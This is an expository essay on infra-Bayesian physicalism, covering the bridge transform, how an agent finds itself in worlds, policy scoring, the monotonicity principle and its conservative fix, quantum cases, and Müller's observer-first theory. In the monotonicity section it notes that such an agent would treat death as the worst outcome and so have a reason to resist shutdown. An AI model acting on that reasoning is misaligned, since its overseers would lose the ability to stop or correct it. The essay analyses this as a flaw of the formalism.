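- It is convex, so it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.
- It is downward closed, so if it contains a contribution, it also contains every contribution that is nowhere larger.
- It is closed, so if its members get closer and closer to some contribution, it contains that contribution too.

A hypothesis must also include at least one full probability distribution.

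These requirements make more sense once we know how the reasoner uses the set. If f gives the loss for each pair, the reasoner evaluates a hypothesis Θ (theta) by its worst case:

$$\Theta(f) = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} \sum_{y,x} \theta(y,x)\, f(y,x)$$

An average of two contributions can't have a higher expected loss than both of them. If losses are never negative, a smaller contribution can't have a higher expected loss than a larger one. Adding averages and smaller contributions to the set therefore never changes the worst case, so requiring the set to include them removes only differences that could never affect a decision. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later application of the formalism, adds that each set of this kind corresponds to exactly one way of assigning worst-case losses.

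### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis and derives which facts about programs' outputs the physical state settles. We represent these facts by the set α (alpha) of all assignments of outputs to programs that the physical state leaves open. If every assignment in α gives a program the same output, the world runs that program. The transform turns a belief about pairs (y, x) into a belief about triples (y, α, x), and this new belief must meet two conditions.

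1. The actual assignment y belongs to α.
2. If we replace y with other assignments in α and leave the physical state x alone, the result is still a belief that the hypothesis allows.

We first apply these conditions without probabilities. Suppose the correct assignment for two programs is 00 and a screen shows 0. The table gives the largest possible α for three hypotheses about the screen.

| What the screen shows | Largest α | What the physical state settles |
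|---|---|---|
| The first program's output | {00, 01} | The first program outputs 0 |
| 1 if the outputs differ, otherwise 0 | {00, 11} | The two outputs are equal |
| Always 0 | {00, 01, 10, 11} | Nothing |

In the first row, we can change the second program's output to 1 and still have an allowed pair, because what the screen shows doesn't depend on that program. We can't add 10 to α, because the first program would then output 1 while the screen showed 0. The world therefore runs the first program and needn't run the second.

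In the second row, the screen determines that the two programs' outputs are equal, but not what either output is. Kosoy and Appel call this kind of fact a physically manifest fact, so the formalism can describe worlds that determine only some of the information about a program.

Smaller sets also satisfy both conditions. In all three rows, α could be {00}, meaning the world runs both programs. The transform can therefore show that a world runs a program, but not that it doesn't. Kosoy explained this to Filan by saying that a more detailed description of the same world could always reveal more computation. This limitation later causes problems for an agent's preferences.

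With probabilities, the second condition applies to whole contributions. Let s be any rule that replaces each assignment with an assignment, possibly the same one. We move the weight of each triple (y, α, x) to (s(y), α, x) and delete it if s(y) isn't in α. We then ignore α and add up the remaining weight for each pair. The result must belong to the hypothesis Θ for every rule s. In symbols, θ satisfies the condition if

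$$\theta_s(y', x) = \sum_{\alpha \ni y'} \;\sum_{y \,:\, s(y) = y'} \theta(y, \alpha, x)$$

is a member of Θ whatever s we choose. Because we sometimes delete weight, the formalism needs contributions with totals below 1.

### A lamp that depends partly on a program

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and we know how likely a lamp is to be on for each output. We don't know how likely each output is, so the hypothesis allows every probability distribution over the two outputs.

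| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| If the program outputs 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| If the program outputs 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Part that both rows share | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each outcome. Here it is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

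The program is unrealized, meaning that the world doesn't run it, in the triples where α contains both outputs. The weight on these triples stays if we replace every output with 0, so it can't exceed the probabilities in the first row of the table. It also stays if we replace every output with 1, so it can't exceed those in the second row. It can therefore be at most 0.2 with the lamp on and 0.3 with the lamp off. So the program is unrealized with a probability of at most 0.5, which is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two rows.

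Building such a lamp shows why this is reasonable. We toss a fair coin. On heads, we ignore the program and turn the lamp on with probability 0.4. On tails, we run the program and turn the lamp on only if the output is 0. If the program outputs 0, the lamp is on with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. If it outputs 1, the probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. This device matches the table but runs the program only half the time. Kosoy and Appel prove that no device of this type can run the program with probability less than the total variation distance.

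The transform also allows the program to run every time, so the probability that it runs could be anything from 0.5 to 1. Because the highest probability that a program runs is always 1, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* instead measures the highest probability that it doesn't run.

The same work says that allowing every rule s in the definition "doesn't feel fully principled". Γ consists of assignments of outputs to programs, but s can replace one whole assignment with any other, regardless of which programs' outputs change. The work's results mainly use the fact that some rule leads from any assignment to any other, so they might still hold under a narrower definition.

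If we allowed only reversible rules for the lamp, we could leave the outputs alone or swap them, but we couldn't replace both with 0. This would change the maximum probability that the program is unrealized to 6/11, or about 0.55, but it wouldn't change the results for lamps that ignore the program or follow it perfectly.

### What counts as running a program

Kosoy and Appel justify the bridge transform mostly by its mathematical properties. If we ignore α in the result, we get the original hypothesis back, so the transform doesn't change any beliefs about physics. Adding details to the physical state also doesn't change which programs run, as long as those details don't depend on the outputs in any new way. For example, if we include dust on the lamp that settles the same way whatever the program outputs, the limit stays at 0.5.

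The definition counts more things as running a program than ordinary usage does. A printed list of a program's outputs counts if different outputs would have changed the print. The method of calculation doesn't matter. If a hypothesis allows only assignments in which two programs have the same output, a world that runs one also runs the other. Geiger and colleagues' two circuits for comparing pairs of objects would count as running the same programs, because they always give the same answer. Chalmers's definition could distinguish them, because it requires a separate physical part for each component of a program.

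This avoids the problem of finding a program's parts in matter, but it may count too many things as running a mind. If someone had reliably predicted which hand you would raise in a red room and written it down, the note would count as running you on that input, at least if your output is only the choice of hand.

### Why a single probability distribution isn't enough

The bridge transform requires Knightian uncertainty about the outputs, meaning that the hypothesis allows a range of probabilities for them. Suppose a reasoner is instead certain that a program outputs 0. If α contained 1, we could replace 0 with 1 and get a belief that gives weight to output 1, which the hypothesis doesn't allow. So α contains only 0, and the reasoner must conclude that every world, even an empty one, runs the program.

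Giving each output an ordinary probability doesn't help much. Suppose the hypothesis gives each output a probability of exactly 1/2, and the lamp ignores the program. We would like to conclude that the world needn't run the program. Consider a belief whose weights add up to 1, in which α contains both outputs with probability 0.2, split evenly between output 0 and output 1. Replacing output 1 with output 0 wherever α contains both moves 0.1 of the weight, which raises output 0 from 0.5 to 0.6, more than the hypothesis allows. Any nonzero probability that α contains both outputs would also raise output 0 above 0.5, so no belief with a total weight of 1 can leave the output open.

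If the hypothesis allows every probability for output 0, weights of 0.6 and 1 are both acceptable, and the bridge transform can leave the program unrealized. However, the result then depends on what the reasoner knows in advance. A reasoner whose hypotheses all include the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 must conclude that every world runs that sum.

### Combining hypotheses about different kinds of worlds

A reasoner usually has several hypotheses, each with a prior weight. Kosoy and Appel show with a simple example that averaging these hypotheses before applying the bridge transform can destroy information.

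An example from infra-Bayesian physicalism has a program that outputs 0 or 1 and a physical state that is also 0 or 1. The state equals the output in hypothesis A and is its opposite in hypothesis B. Each world runs the program, because anyone who knows which hypothesis is true can infer the output from the state.

| | Output 0 | Output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | State 0 | State 1 |
| Hypothesis B | State 1 | State 0 |
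| Average of A and B | State 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2 | State 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2 |

After averaging, the state has the same distribution for both outputs, so the total variation distance is zero and the program needn't run. But the reasoner was certain the world ran the program and unsure only about which code the world used.

Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, drop the physical states, and only then average the results using the prior weights. If $\Theta_i$ is a hypothesis and $\zeta_i$ its prior weight, the combined belief is

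$$B = \sum_i \zeta_i \, \text{Br}(\Theta_i)$$

where Br stands for the bridge transform with the physical states left out. What remains are beliefs about pairs (y, α), which have the same form for every hypothesis. Worlds made of cells and worlds made of particles therefore have something in common, even though they share no physical events.

We get the same result if we label every physical state with its hypothesis before averaging. Output 0 then leads to "0 in A" or "1 in B", and output 1 leads to "1 in A" or "0 in B". The two outputs have no possible state in common, so the program must run.

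The average would correctly describe a single world in which a coin toss determined which of the two codes was used and left no record. If the physical state included the coin, the output would be manifest again. Which computations count as running under a hypothesis can therefore depend on how much detail its physical states contain.

The formalism doesn't determine the weights $\zeta_i$. Kosoy told Filan that they should come from a simplicity prior, which she and Appel hadn't yet defined for these hypotheses. One could adapt Solomonoff's construction by letting the machines consult an oracle, with Knightian uncertainty about its answers.

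### How an agent finds itself

An agent in this formalism is a program G that takes a history of actions and observations and outputs the next action. We treat G run on each possible history as a separate program on the list, so an assignment in Γ specifies what the agent would do after every possible history. The agent needs to know its own source code, which is possible in principle because programs can be written to reproduce their own code.

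In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers what the physical world would be like if its program responded to a red room by raising its left hand, and if the program raised its right hand instead. If the hypothesis gives different worlds in the two cases, the world runs the agent on the input "red room", so the hypothesis predicts that observation.

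We can apply this to worlds where the only possible inputs are a red room and a green room. Each input has two possible responses, so there are four possible assignments of responses to inputs.

| World | Assignments in the largest α | What the agent sees there |
|---|---|---|
| One robot running G in a red room | 2 | Red |
| Two robots running G in red rooms | 2 | Red |
| One robot in a red room and one in a green room | 1 | Red in one branch, green in another |
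| No robot | 4 | Nothing |

In the first row, the robot's hands show G's output for red but not for green. A second robot in a red room adds no information about G, because its hands depend on the same output.

The hypotheses in the table only have to describe the physics and how it depends on what programs output. None of them contains a bridge rule. They need no address, because the agent looks for its program anywhere in the world, and no translation, because the program's input is already the observation.

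Kosoy told Filan that an agent can more or less ignore a world that never runs it, because such a world implies nothing about what the agent will see. This is how evidence affects an agent that chooses its whole plan in advance. When it decides what to do if it sees red, worlds that don't run it with red as input matter little, because its response to red would change nothing physical in them.

### How to score a policy

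A policy π specifies an action for every history. To score one, the agent takes the combined belief B and keeps only the contributions whose entire weight is on outcomes consistent with the policy. If $C_\pi$ is the set of consistent pairs (y, α) and L gives the loss for each pair, the score is

$$\text{Loss}(\pi) = \max_{\theta \in B,\ \theta \text{ on } C_\pi} \;\sum_{y,\alpha} \theta(y,\alpha)\, L(y,\alpha)$$

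The agent chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case loss. The loss function L depends only on the outputs of programs and on which facts about them are physically manifest. A selfish agent can care about which histories the world runs it on, and an unselfish one can care about programs that represent other people.

This calculation also requires Knightian uncertainty about the agent's own actions. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and the agent assigns probability 0.9 to going left and 0.1 to going right. To evaluate going right, it would keep only contributions with no weight on going left, so their total weight would be at most 0.1. The expected loss could then be at most 0.1, however bad the consequences. If the agent were certain of going left, going right would appear to have no loss. A hypothesis that allows every probability for each action avoids this problem.

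Kosoy and Appel also have to decide which outcomes are consistent with a policy. The simplest rule would require G to follow the policy on every history, but under that rule the agent couldn't learn anything. Someone could run the agent with false memories, and if it took responsibility for those copies, it couldn't rely on its own memory.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism requires G to follow the policy on a history only if the world also runs G on every earlier part of that history and G's outputs there match the remembered actions. A Boltzmann brain fails this test if nobody in its world lived through the events it remembers. If the agent has a computer for running other programs, the rule also excludes histories in which that computer has given a wrong answer.

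Sleep and anesthesia don't break this chain because, as Kosoy explained to Filan, its continuity is logical rather than physical. The time between two observations doesn't matter, and neither does what happens in between. Kosoy and Appel called their rule tentative. They had proved that it never depends on what a policy prescribes for histories that the policy makes impossible, but they hadn't yet shown that agents using it learn well.

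### Observation-based hypotheses as a special case

A theory of worlds should still give the usual answers when an agent interacts with its environment only through actions and observations. Kosoy and Appel prove that theirs does, under certain conditions.

Suppose an agent goes through a left or right door into a red or green room, then raises its left or right hand. The left door leads to a red room with probability 0.9, and the right door does so with probability 0.4. The agent's loss is 1 in a green room and 0 in a red one.

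To turn this into a physicalist hypothesis, we let the physical states be the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 complete sequences of actions and observations. The agent could face five different histories: the start, and each of the two rooms behind each of the two doors. It has two possible actions in each, so Γ has $2^5 = 32$ assignments, one for every policy. The hypothesis combines Knightian uncertainty about the agent's policy with the probabilities of the rooms behind each door.

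If the agent goes left, sees red and raises its left hand, this sequence determines G's outputs at the start and after going left and seeing red. The other three outputs remain open, so the largest α contains $2^3 = 8$ assignments. The world therefore runs the agent on exactly the two histories that occur. Without the final action, nothing in the sequence would depend on how the agent responds to the red room, so under the formalism, the agent wouldn't count as having seen it.

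Going left then has a worst-case loss of 0.1 and going right 0.6, as in the ordinary calculation. Kosoy and Appel's theorem covers any finite environment in which an observation depends only on the actions taken before it, including environments described by sets of probability distributions. In the theorem, a selfish agent's loss depends on the history it experiences.

The result can fail if the environment contains simulations of the agent. Suppose the room behind the left door is one of two colors, and a computer there simulates how the agent would respond if it went left and saw the other color. An observation-based agent that goes left expects to experience only the real room, but the physicalist agent also counts the simulated one as an experience. For agents with access to a computer, the theorem therefore assumes that the other programs on the list carry no information about the agent's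 own choices.

The prior can still treat observation-based hypotheses differently from ordinary physics. In the door example, the agent's actions are linked to the physical sequence through G, so the hypothesis must specify the agent's source code. Kosoy and Appel conclude that if this code is complex, a simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses gives the hypothesis little weight.

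## What infra-Bayesian physicalism settles and what it costs

By definition, Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses contain no bridge rule, so a prior over them doesn't penalize a world for being hard to connect with an observer. The information that other theories put into an address and a translation is instead in the agent's source code, G. Those bits don't lower any hypothesis's prior weight, because the agent has to know G before it assigns any weights.

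This makes the towel exception complex. Kosoy and Appel argue that specifying the moment when the agent's camera goes black takes about as many bits as the agent's source code. For a program of a million bits, the exception's weight would be about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. We also can't move the exception into the bridge, as we could in Hutter's scheme. But the argument depends on using a language without a short name for G. Kosoy and Appel mention that we could measure complexity relative to the agent's own code, and the exception would then be simple again.

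People don't know their own source code. Kosoy answers that a person can follow the theory's advice as a procedure, and only the procedure needs access to its own code. But several programs can meet this requirement, and they may give different advice. The answer is also less useful to someone who wants to know which worlds contain people like us, because nobody has written down the program a human brain runs.

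Christiano's simulators lose the advantage they had from needing a shorter bridge. They remain possible, since the inhabitants of a simple world could still run G on copied data and later change the data. Kosoy and Appel expect that such hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. They hope that an agent could then protect itself with a consensus algorithm, which acts only when all the leading hypotheses agree. This would work if the true hypothesis had a thousandth of the simulators' weight, but not if it had only $2^{-500}$ of their weight. Which of these is closer to the actual ratio depends on a prior that Kosoy and Appel haven't defined.

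Sets of distributions also help with worlds too large for the agent to describe completely, including any world that contains the agent. In an example Kosoy discussed with Filan, the even-numbered bits of a stream follow a pattern and the odd-numbered bits don't match anything in the agent's prior. A Bayesian who treats the odd bits as coin tosses may fail to learn the pattern in the even bits. A hypothesis that describes the even bits and allows every distribution for the odd ones is still true, so the agent can rely on it.

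### Worlds in which the choice makes no difference

Since Kosoy and Appel average hypotheses only after the bridge transform, a policy's total loss is a weighted sum of its worst-case losses under the separate hypotheses:

$$\text{Loss}(\pi) = \sum_i \zeta_i \, \text{Loss}_i(\pi)$$

A hypothesis can affect the choice between two policies only if the policies have different losses under it. Suppose a selfish agent can raise its left or right hand, and its loss depends on what it sees next. If a world runs several copies of the agent with different experiences, Kosoy and Appel use the lowest loss among the copies.

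| World | Prior weight | Loss for left | Loss for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never runs the agent | 0.500 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs one copy, which benefits from raising its left hand | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
| Runs the agent on every possible history | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 0.500 | 0.501 |

The agent raises its left hand because of a world with a weight of one in a thousand. Only worlds that produce the agent can influence what it does, so theories of origins also get credit that they couldn't get from observation-based hypotheses.

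However, the weights stay the same, so although the agent acts as if it were in the world with one copy, the theory doesn't make that world more probable. This gives only a partial answer to someone who wants to know how likely a world is, and not just what to do.

Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that if an agent's loss depends only on its actions and not on what it observes, its choice still matters in a world that runs every history, but they consider such loss functions contrived. The rule about the best-off copy seems to me a bigger problem. Suppose an agent that loves red rooms and hates green ones must choose between a 99 percent chance of a red room and a machine that puts one copy of it in a red room and another in a green one. The machine has a loss of 0 and the gamble has a loss of 0.01, so the agent chooses the machine.

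The same reasoning applies to Boltzmann brains. The agent can disregard a single brain with false memories, because nothing ran G on the earlier parts of the remembered history. But in a universe that lasts $e^{10^{122}}$ seconds, other fluctuations could run G on those parts. The universe would then run the agent on practically every history, so such a universe would hardly affect the agent's decisions.

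This has nearly the same effect as Carroll's proposal to give such theories almost no weight, but it doesn't need a special rule in the prior. It is odd in a similar way, because how soon space decays can determine whether a theory affects the agent's choices. A selfish agent loses nothing if its experiences all occur anyway, but someone who cares about what happens on this particular Earth has more reason to object.

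### Why more computation is never worse

The original bridge transform never rules out that a world runs a program, since a more detailed description of the world might reveal more computation. For example, a lamp described only as on or off might have marks on its filament that depend on some program. Adding such details can therefore only narrow the possibilities, not contradict an earlier conclusion.

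The cost appears when the agent evaluates outcomes. Recall that α is the set of assignments that the physical state leaves open, so a smaller α means that the world runs more. If a hypothesis allows the pair (y, α), it also allows (y, α′) for every smaller set α′ that still contains y. The agent prepares for the worst case, so it treats (y, α) as if its loss were

$$L_{\max}(y, \alpha) = \max_{y \in \alpha' \subseteq \alpha} L(y, \alpha')$$

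A smaller α has fewer subsets, so this maximum can't be larger for a smaller α than for a larger one that contains it. So whatever loss function we start with, the agent behaves as if running more computations never made things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

Suppose an agent can have only two experiences, a red room and a green room, and we want it to prefer not existing to seeing the green room. The last column of the table gives, for each case, the largest of the losses we want in that case and in every case with more computation.

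| The world runs the agent on | Loss we want | Loss the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither room | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Green only | 1 | 1 |
| Both rooms | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent no longer prefers nonexistence to the green room, and it doesn't mind if someone adds a copy in a green room to a world that already has one in a red room. In general, running neither program must be the worst case and running both must be the best. Death is then the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and Kosoy and Appel note that this gives it a reason to resist being shut down. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a separate world can never do harm, however miserable its inhabitants.

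A reader asked how this could describe people, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy replied that she didn't know. She and Appel had listed four possible responses, roughly from the most to the least plausible:

1. Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. We would then need a separate theory of observers who expect to be one copy rather than another.
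2. The formalism is wrong. Keeping only the largest sets α would remove the principle, but it would spoil the rule that better information only narrows the possibilities, and probably the agent's ability to learn.
3. Nobody has experienced their own death before, so a reasonable prior gives some weight to an afterlife. Someone who seems to prefer death to suffering may simply not believe that death is the end.
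4. We should accept the strange consequences.

The third response is hard to test because it turns a preference into a belief. Many people say they expect nothing after death and would still choose it over prolonged torture. The principle also came from a decision about how to treat missing detail, so it is weak evidence about what anyone should value. So I find the second response the most natural.

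### A transform that can leave programs out

Kosoy later worked out a version along these lines, which Ogren presents in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025). It starts with computationalist hypotheses, which are sets of contributions over pairs (y, α), without physical states. In every pair with positive weight, y must belong to α. If we replace y by any rule s and delete the weight that falls outside α, the result must also belong to the set. A hypothesis therefore can't assign certainty to a program's output unless the world runs that program. Similarly, if one program's output determines whether a second program runs, the world has to run the first.

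The conservative bridge transform derives such a hypothesis from a theory of physics. We apply the original transform, keep only the contributions in which α is as large as possible, and add whatever the conditions above require. In Kosoy's informal reading, a program now runs only if the physical hypothesis contains a reason why it must. For instance, if a screen always shows 0, the world runs none of the programs. Ogren proves that the conservative transform can produce every computationalist hypothesis, including those in which certain programs don't run. An agent can then use the losses we wanted in the two-room example.

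Infra-Bayesian physicalism has the drawback that Kosoy and Appel expected, as a very small example shows. Suppose there is one program, which outputs 1 or 2, and only one possible physical state, so nothing in the world could depend on the output.

| What the hypothesis allows | Original transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Either output | The world may or may not run the program | The world doesn't run the program |
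| Only output 1 | The world runs the program | The world runs the program |

Ruling out output 2 makes the belief more precise. This only removes possibilities under the original transform, but under the conservative one it adds a possibility that the vaguer belief had excluded. A reasoner who works out the program's output goes from being certain that the world doesn't run the program to being certain that it does, although the physics is the same.

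Kosoy thinks part of the old principle will survive in any theory of learning. An agent can discover that a program is running, but it can't become confident that a program isn't running, because some unseen detail might depend on the program.

### Whose knowledge determines what runs

The example raises the question of whether there is an objective fact about which programs a world runs. Kosoy and Appel grant that there might seem to be none, because the hypothesis only describes what some agent knows, and anything certain under it automatically counts as physically manifest.

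They then suggest a reply. The agent is part of the physical world, so its memory records any mathematical fact it has learned. A second agent who knows that the first reasons correctly must agree that the fact is manifest in that world. Kosoy and Appel would like to turn this into a theorem about when physicalist agents agree, but they haven't proved one.

The reply works only for worlds that contain someone who has learned the fact, but a prior also covers worlds without such a person. A reasoner who already knows a sum and one who hasn't yet added the numbers can disagree about whether the empty toy ring runs that sum, and nothing in the ring can settle their disagreement. The result therefore depends on which facts one takes for granted, much as the weights depend on the choice of language.

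Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism" and says that it can be seen as a rejection of physicalism, because under it a physical theory has no meaning without beliefs about mathematics. This is a large concession for someone who wanted a prior over worlds described from no one's point of view. A critic also doubted that a theory in which only information exists could explain conscious experience, which ordinary materialism already struggles to explain. That objection applies to any account that identifies observers with programs.

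### Quantum states

The probabilities for a single kind of measurement leave out the signs of the amplitudes, so they can't represent a quantum state. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* avoids this problem by considering all possible measurements on the agent and its environment together. For each policy, squared amplitudes give the probabilities of each measurement's results. Quantum mechanics gives no joint probabilities for incompatible measurements, so the hypothesis allows every joint distribution that matches these probabilities for each individual measurement.

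The model doesn't include collapse, whereas on the Copenhagen interpretation each observation collapses the quantum state to a single result. The two approaches differ even for one qubit, a quantum system with two basic states, 0 and 1. Suppose both states have amplitude $1/\sqrt{2}$. The agent observes the qubit and then takes action A or B. Its policy is to take A whatever it sees.

1. On the Copenhagen interpretation, the probability that the agent doesn't see 1 is 1/2.
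2. Some measurement on the agent and qubit together has a result φ with probability 2/3 under this policy, but probability 0 under both policies that take B after seeing 1.
3. If the world doesn't run the agent on 1, α must contain one of those two policies, so the physical state can't include φ.
4. The other results have a total probability of only 1/3. So the probability that the world doesn't run the agent on 1 is at most 1/3.

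Other measurements lower this limit to $1 - \sqrt{3}/2$, or about 0.13. By symmetry, the same limit applies to seeing 0. The world therefore runs the agent on both observations with probability at least 0.73. This result is closer to the many-worlds interpretation than to Copenhagen.

The agreement is better for very likely or very unlikely observations. Let p be the Copenhagen probability of some set of complete histories, and let N be the highest probability that the world runs the agent on none of them. The proofs give

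$$1 - \sqrt{2p - p^2} \;\leq\; N \;\leq\; 1 - p$$

If p is one in a million, N lies between about 0.9986 and 0.999999. An agent that tests quantum mechanics many times can therefore expect its data to fit the usual probabilities, since p becomes tiny for any data that clearly violate them.

The agent's losses differ from those under the Copenhagen interpretation in a similar way. If the agent loses 1 unless it sees 0, its expected loss is 0.5 under the Copenhagen interpretation but about 0.13 under infra-Bayesian physicalism, because only the best-off copy counts. Over many steps, the lowest achievable average losses are the same if the agent can get from any state of its environment to any other, but they can differ if the first observation has permanent effects.

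The work also covers Wigner's friend, a thought experiment in which a friend measures a particle inside a laboratory and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. If the friend assumes that her measurement caused a collapse, she predicts even odds for a result that Wigner is certain to get, so she may choose the wrong action if she cares about what he sees. The physicalist calculation gives the same policy as quantum mechanics without collapse.

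These results concern a toy model that separates the agent from its environment and writes the agent's policy directly into the laws of motion. A realistic hypothesis would have to explain how the agent came to exist and why its program affects matter, and the work offers only an informal outline of such a "theory of origin". Kosoy adds that the results for the conservative transform still need checking. Another reader asked whether any precise interpretation of quantum mechanics could be treated this way. The reply was that other approaches first have to choose which set of branches counts as the real worlds, and their expected losses depend on that choice.

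### The missing prior and the missing theory of learning

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel left a Solomonoff-like prior over physicalist hypotheses for future work. Kosoy has since sketched one. In the sketch, a machine receives some random bits and others whose probabilities are unspecified. It can look up what programs output under the actual assignment y and an alternative y′, and it determines whether the physical world rules out y′. It may rule out y′ only if at least one output it looked up differs between y and y′. The prior therefore includes the test for whether a program is running, since a world can't distinguish two outputs without depending on them. The weights would still vary with the reference machine.

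Ogren considers the lack of a connection to learning theory the largest remaining gap. The aim is to bound an agent's regret, the difference between its loss and that of the best policy it could have followed. Kosoy and Appel conjectured in 2021 that low regret should be possible if an experiment that causes little loss can reveal the true hypothesis.

Experiments in the physical world can do irreversible damage, so an agent may have no safe way to learn from them. Kosoy therefore proposes that the agent learn about mathematics instead. In a training phase, one part of the agent runs programs on a simulator and studies their outputs. It then writes the program that a separate controller uses to act in the world. Kosoy's criterion requires the regret to approach zero as the available computing time grows. The criterion does not count the side effects of the agent's own simulations, even though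 in this theory a simulated person is as real as any other.

The proposal defines a criterion but includes no proof that any algorithm satisfies it. It also takes the prior over the physical world as given, so an agent that met the criterion would learn which plans work best according to that prior, but not whether the prior was good.

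## Approaches that do without a prior over worlds

Kosoy and Appel remove the bridge rule, but they still need weights for worlds. Other theorists give up different parts of the project. Some start from observers and derive the world from them, some stop treating the weights as beliefs, and some keep the weights but drop the address.

### Starting from the observer

Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, proposes a theory in which observers come first. An observer state is everything in an observer's memory, conscious or not, together with what the observer perceives at that moment. Müller represents it as a finite string of bits, and every finite string is a state of some conceivable observer. At each step, the string x gains one more bit a, with the chance

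$$P(a \mid x) = \frac{M(xa)}{M(x0) + M(x1)}$$

where M is the Solomonoff prior. Müller means this as an objective chance and not as a belief. An insect crawling over the edge of a table has a large chance of falling, even if it is too simple to expect anything. Only the observer's state affects these chances, so there are no laws of physics at the bottom of the theory.

Laws appear as a consequence of this approach. Müller's main theorem states that, for any computable probability distribution μ over streams of bits, with probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ the observer's chances will converge in the long run to those given by μ. The proof uses two facts about the Solomonoff prior. Its forecasts converge to those of μ on almost every stream that μ could produce, and it gives those streams at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that μ gives them.

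If μ is simple, a short program produces the observer's bits, and most of what this program computes never reaches the observer. Modeling the rest of the computation helps predict the next bits, and Müller identifies this model with the external world. Tracing the computation backward leads to simpler and simpler states and finally to a starting point, which he compares to the Big Bang.

The theorem guarantees less than this picture suggests. Müller doesn't know whether the chances converge to some computable law with probability one. The probability that the theorem guarantees for any one law can also be tiny. Toy physics seen through a single cell takes 31 bits in our simple code, so its guaranteed probability is about one in two billion. Of those 31 bits, 17 specify the address and translation, so the bridge rule is part of the law that the observer's bits follow.

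### Whether other people share the world

Suppose the laws of Alice's world make it nearly certain that someone in it, whom she calls Bob, will see the Sun rise tomorrow. Bob's own chances depend only on his state, so they could differ from the chances given by those laws. Müller proves that the two sets of chances converge as Bob's state grows, provided that he never dies or forgets anything.

Müller argues informally that, for simple observers, the chances of what Alice sees happen to Bob can differ from the chances of what Bob experiences. By Hutter's rough estimates, describing the laws of physics might take 16,000 bits, and describing one person's location 111. If Bob's whole state could be compressed to 1,000 bits, it would contain too little information to specify Alice's world. Alice would then see Bob watch the sunrise, but an observer in Bob's state would probably experience something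 else. Müller calls such a Bob a "probabilistic zombie".

Müller uses the same idea against the Boltzmann brain problem. Imagine a universe with one Bob on a planet and $10^{90}$ random fluctuations in exactly his state, each of which is about to experience chaos. If Bob reasons by counting copies, he should be practically certain that he will experience chaos too. For Müller, an observer is a state and not a body, so it makes no sense to ask which copy Bob is, only which bits come next. A program that tracks the fluctuations contributes little to the probability of those bits. If it scans the universe for observers of any kind, it will almost never produce Bob's state, and if it searches for his state in particular, it has to contain a full description of that state, which makes it long. Müller concludes that cosmologists can't reject a theory on the grounds that it predicts many Boltzmann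 brains.

His argument omits programs that read Bob's memories from the planet and then switch to a matching fluctuation. Chaos is therefore improbable only to the extent that the search instruction is long, as under UDASSA, and that length depends on the language.

### Chances that no machine settles

Müller counts something as a prediction only if it holds for every universal machine, rather than choosing one as a reference. He accepts that nature doesn't determine the numerical values of the chances. He compares this with the move from Newton's physics to quantum mechanics, when physicists had to accept that nature doesn't determine the result of each measurement. A physicist can explain what a 50 percent chance means only by using more probabilities, yet such claims are useful. Müller thinks a set of priors can be useful in the same way, as long as we don't switch machines partway through.

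Unlike quantum mechanics, Müller's theory gives no definite probabilities for finite series of measurements. He grants that for a given state, a suitable machine can make the chance of the next bit almost any number between zero and one. Some machines therefore make it nearly certain that Bob is about to experience chaos. By Müller's own standard, his theory predicts only that regularities persist in the long run, not that Bob's next second will be normal, and how long that takes depends on the machine.

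The towel example has a stranger consequence in Müller's theory. In Solomonoff induction, the exception for black pixels only gives the reasoner a mistaken expectation. In Müller's theory the chances are real, so covering a camera for the first time could change the physics that its owner observes afterward.

### What an observer state leaves out

The meaning of the individual bits doesn't matter much in Müller's theory. He proves that his set of priors stays the same under any computable renaming of states that preserves the order in which the bits arrived, such as swapping 0s and 1s. His earlier search for a natural machine failed because of renaming, but renaming isn't a problem for this theory because it keeps all the machines.

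The order of the bits does matter, because a state can only grow. The observers in this theory never forget or die. Müller calls his postulates deficient for this reason, and he leaves forgetting to a future theory. Human memory doesn't work like a string that only gets longer, so it isn't clear which string represents a person. To apply the theory to Bob, we also need a function that reads his state from Alice's world. Anyone who uses Müller's theorems to predict a particular person's experience has to say where that person's brain ends, although Müller doesn't need to do so to prove them.

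Müller argues that, under this theory, running a computer simulation of a person in pain harms nobody if the simulation takes in no data from outside. The program contributes the same amount to the simulated person's chances whether or not anyone runs it. If the simulation does receive data from our world, what we do affects those chances, and causing pain is wrong. I would not rely on the theory for moral conclusions until it can handle death and forgetting.

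### Weights as degrees of concern

Wei Dai, who first proposed UDASSA, questions what the weights of worlds mean. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, he considers four interpretations.

| Which worlds are real | What a weight expresses | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One | Belief about which one it is | We know nothing about what made that world real |
| All | Belief about which one I am in | No world seems more likely at first, but the weights can't all be equal |
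| All, to different degrees | How real each world is | The degrees seem arbitrary |
| All | How much I care about each world | The degrees of concern seem arbitrary |

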